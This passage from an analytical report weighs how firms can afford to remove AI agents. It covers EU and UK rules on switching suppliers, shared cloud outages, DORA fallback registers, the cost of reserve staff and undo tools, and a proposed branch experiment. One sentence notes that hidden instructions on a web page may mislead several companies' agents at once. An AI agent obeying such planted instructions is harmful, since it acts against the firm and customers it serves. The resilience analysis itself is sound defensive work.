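Article 23, as reproduced by DATUREX, covers obstacles to moving a customer's data and digital assets to another provider or to the customer's own computers. If a supplier can't meet the normal deadline for technical reasons, Article 25 allows it up to seven months, about as long as the Pentagon took to remove Claude. The supplier must keep the service running in the meantime, and DATUREX's copy of the article also lets the customer extend the period once. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for switching,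 but DLA Piper notes that they can still impose penalties for ending a contract early.

The Data Act makes it easier for a firm to leave a vendor but does nothing to preserve its ability to work without agents. It may also offer less protection for customised agents. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes an existing exception for fully bespoke services and two proposed exemptions for contracts signed by 12 September 2025. The proposed exemptions cover smaller firms and custom-made services, according to the European Commission's *Digital package*. The Council and Parliament were still debating the switching rules in June 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). Agents adapted closely to one firm's work are likely to be among the hardest to replace, so these exceptions could exclude some of the customers who most need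 the right to switch.

In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier, such as a cloud or AI company whose services include agents, as a critical third party to the financial sector. Under regulators' rules in force since January 2025, a designated supplier's duties include preparing for an orderly end to its services. These rules too support vendor exit, but because they apply to the supplier, they do not require a bank to keep staff who could do an agent's work.

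### Suppliers that fail together

Switching suppliers protects a firm only if the second supplier still works when the first fails. Suppose two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from outages at a cloud company they both use, both are down at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year.

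The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed on the same day because they shared cloud infrastructure. One newsletter is weak evidence of the cause, but a firm can ask its suppliers which clouds they depend on.

A second supplier also can't serve as a fallback if its agents have the same weakness as the first supplier's. This can happen even when the suppliers share no equipment. For example, hidden instructions on a web page may be able to mislead several companies' agents.

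Article 29 of DORA requires financial firms to consider whether a supplier would be hard to replace, whether they rely on closely connected suppliers, and what risks subcontractors bring. This could reveal that suppliers share a cloud provider, but each firm assesses only its own position. If 30 banks name the same company as their backup, none of their plans will show that it might have to take on 30 large customers in one week. DORA already requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, and authorities can request it. If the register also listed the planned fallback for each critical service, authorities could see when many firms are relying on the same one.

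### What reversibility costs, and who pays

Software for undoing agents' actions can require fairly little code. Atomix needs about 17 lines for each tool, compared with 30 to 50 for two other methods that also stopped every unwanted email. Chen and colleagues found that tasks took about a quarter less time with their system, but they left out the time agents spent waiting for people's approval.

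People are usually the larger expense. In the retailer's case, about 16 full-time staff could handle the refunds without the agent. If each costs £35,000 a year and the agent costs £60,000, the agent saves £500,000 a year. Staying ready to remove it might cost:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Two seven-day drills with 20 staff | £45,000 |
| Maintaining the old refund software | £30,000 |
| Testing a second supplier's agent | £15,000 |
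| Total | £90,000 |

The retailer would give up 18% of its saving, a modest case of Collingridge's trade-off between flexibility and efficiency. But this assumes that the reserve staff have other useful work. If the retailer had to employ 16 people solely as backup for the agent, their £560,000 cost would wipe out the saving. A firm can therefore keep skills most cheaply by moving experienced staff to related jobs, though this becomes harder as agents take over those jobs too.

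The retailer pays for its fallback, but much of the benefit goes to customers, who would otherwise wait for their refunds. A competitor without a fallback can charge lower prices until it needs one. An industry-wide rule requiring fallbacks would remove that advantage. Some costs, such as maintaining old software, are harder for small firms to bear, but a shop with ten refunds a day may need only one employee who remembers how to process them.

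Undoing an agent's actions can shift costs to outsiders. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that online merchants may resist rollbacks because frequent cancellations make demand hard to predict. Easy rollbacks could also make developers and users less careful if somebody else pays for their agents' mistakes. The paper suggests making rollbacks available only to users who pay an insurance premium or part of the cost. The hotel's cancellation fee works a little like this, because the travel agency pays when its agent's booking is cancelled.

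### Which measures make agent exit cheaper

The best-tested measures do little for agent exit. The estimates below are rough, and the last column gives the basis for each.

| Measure | Effect on the cost of agent exit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Undo logs, compensating actions and staged commits | Small: fewer unfinished tasks to clear up | Tests on simulated services |
| Replaceable models and portable prompts | Little or none, and they may encourage wider use of agents | Company surveys and reasoning |
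| Memory that people can read | Moderate, if the agent holds knowledge that staff lack | Reasoning |
| Expiring permissions | Small, unless renewal depends on a drill | Reasoning |
| Regular practice for staff | Potentially large | Mixed studies of skill loss, mostly in medicine and programming |
| A maintained fallback with drills | Potentially large | Reasoning, and experience with other technology |

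Researchers have only recently begun to measure recovery, even from agents' individual actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found that 27 of 435 works dealt with rollback and none measured recovery. SecondChance and UndoBench have since measured recovery from individual errors, but neither tests whether an organisation can work without its agents. Banks' tests of their exit plans could supply some figures on this if the tests included handing work back to people.

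An experiment could provide better evidence. A company with 40 similar branches could choose 20 at random to do an agent's work by hand one day a month. After a year, it could switch off the agent in all 40 and measure how long each branch took to restore acceptable service. The difference between the two groups would show how much the practice shortened that time, and the company could compare that benefit with the hours its staff spent practicing.
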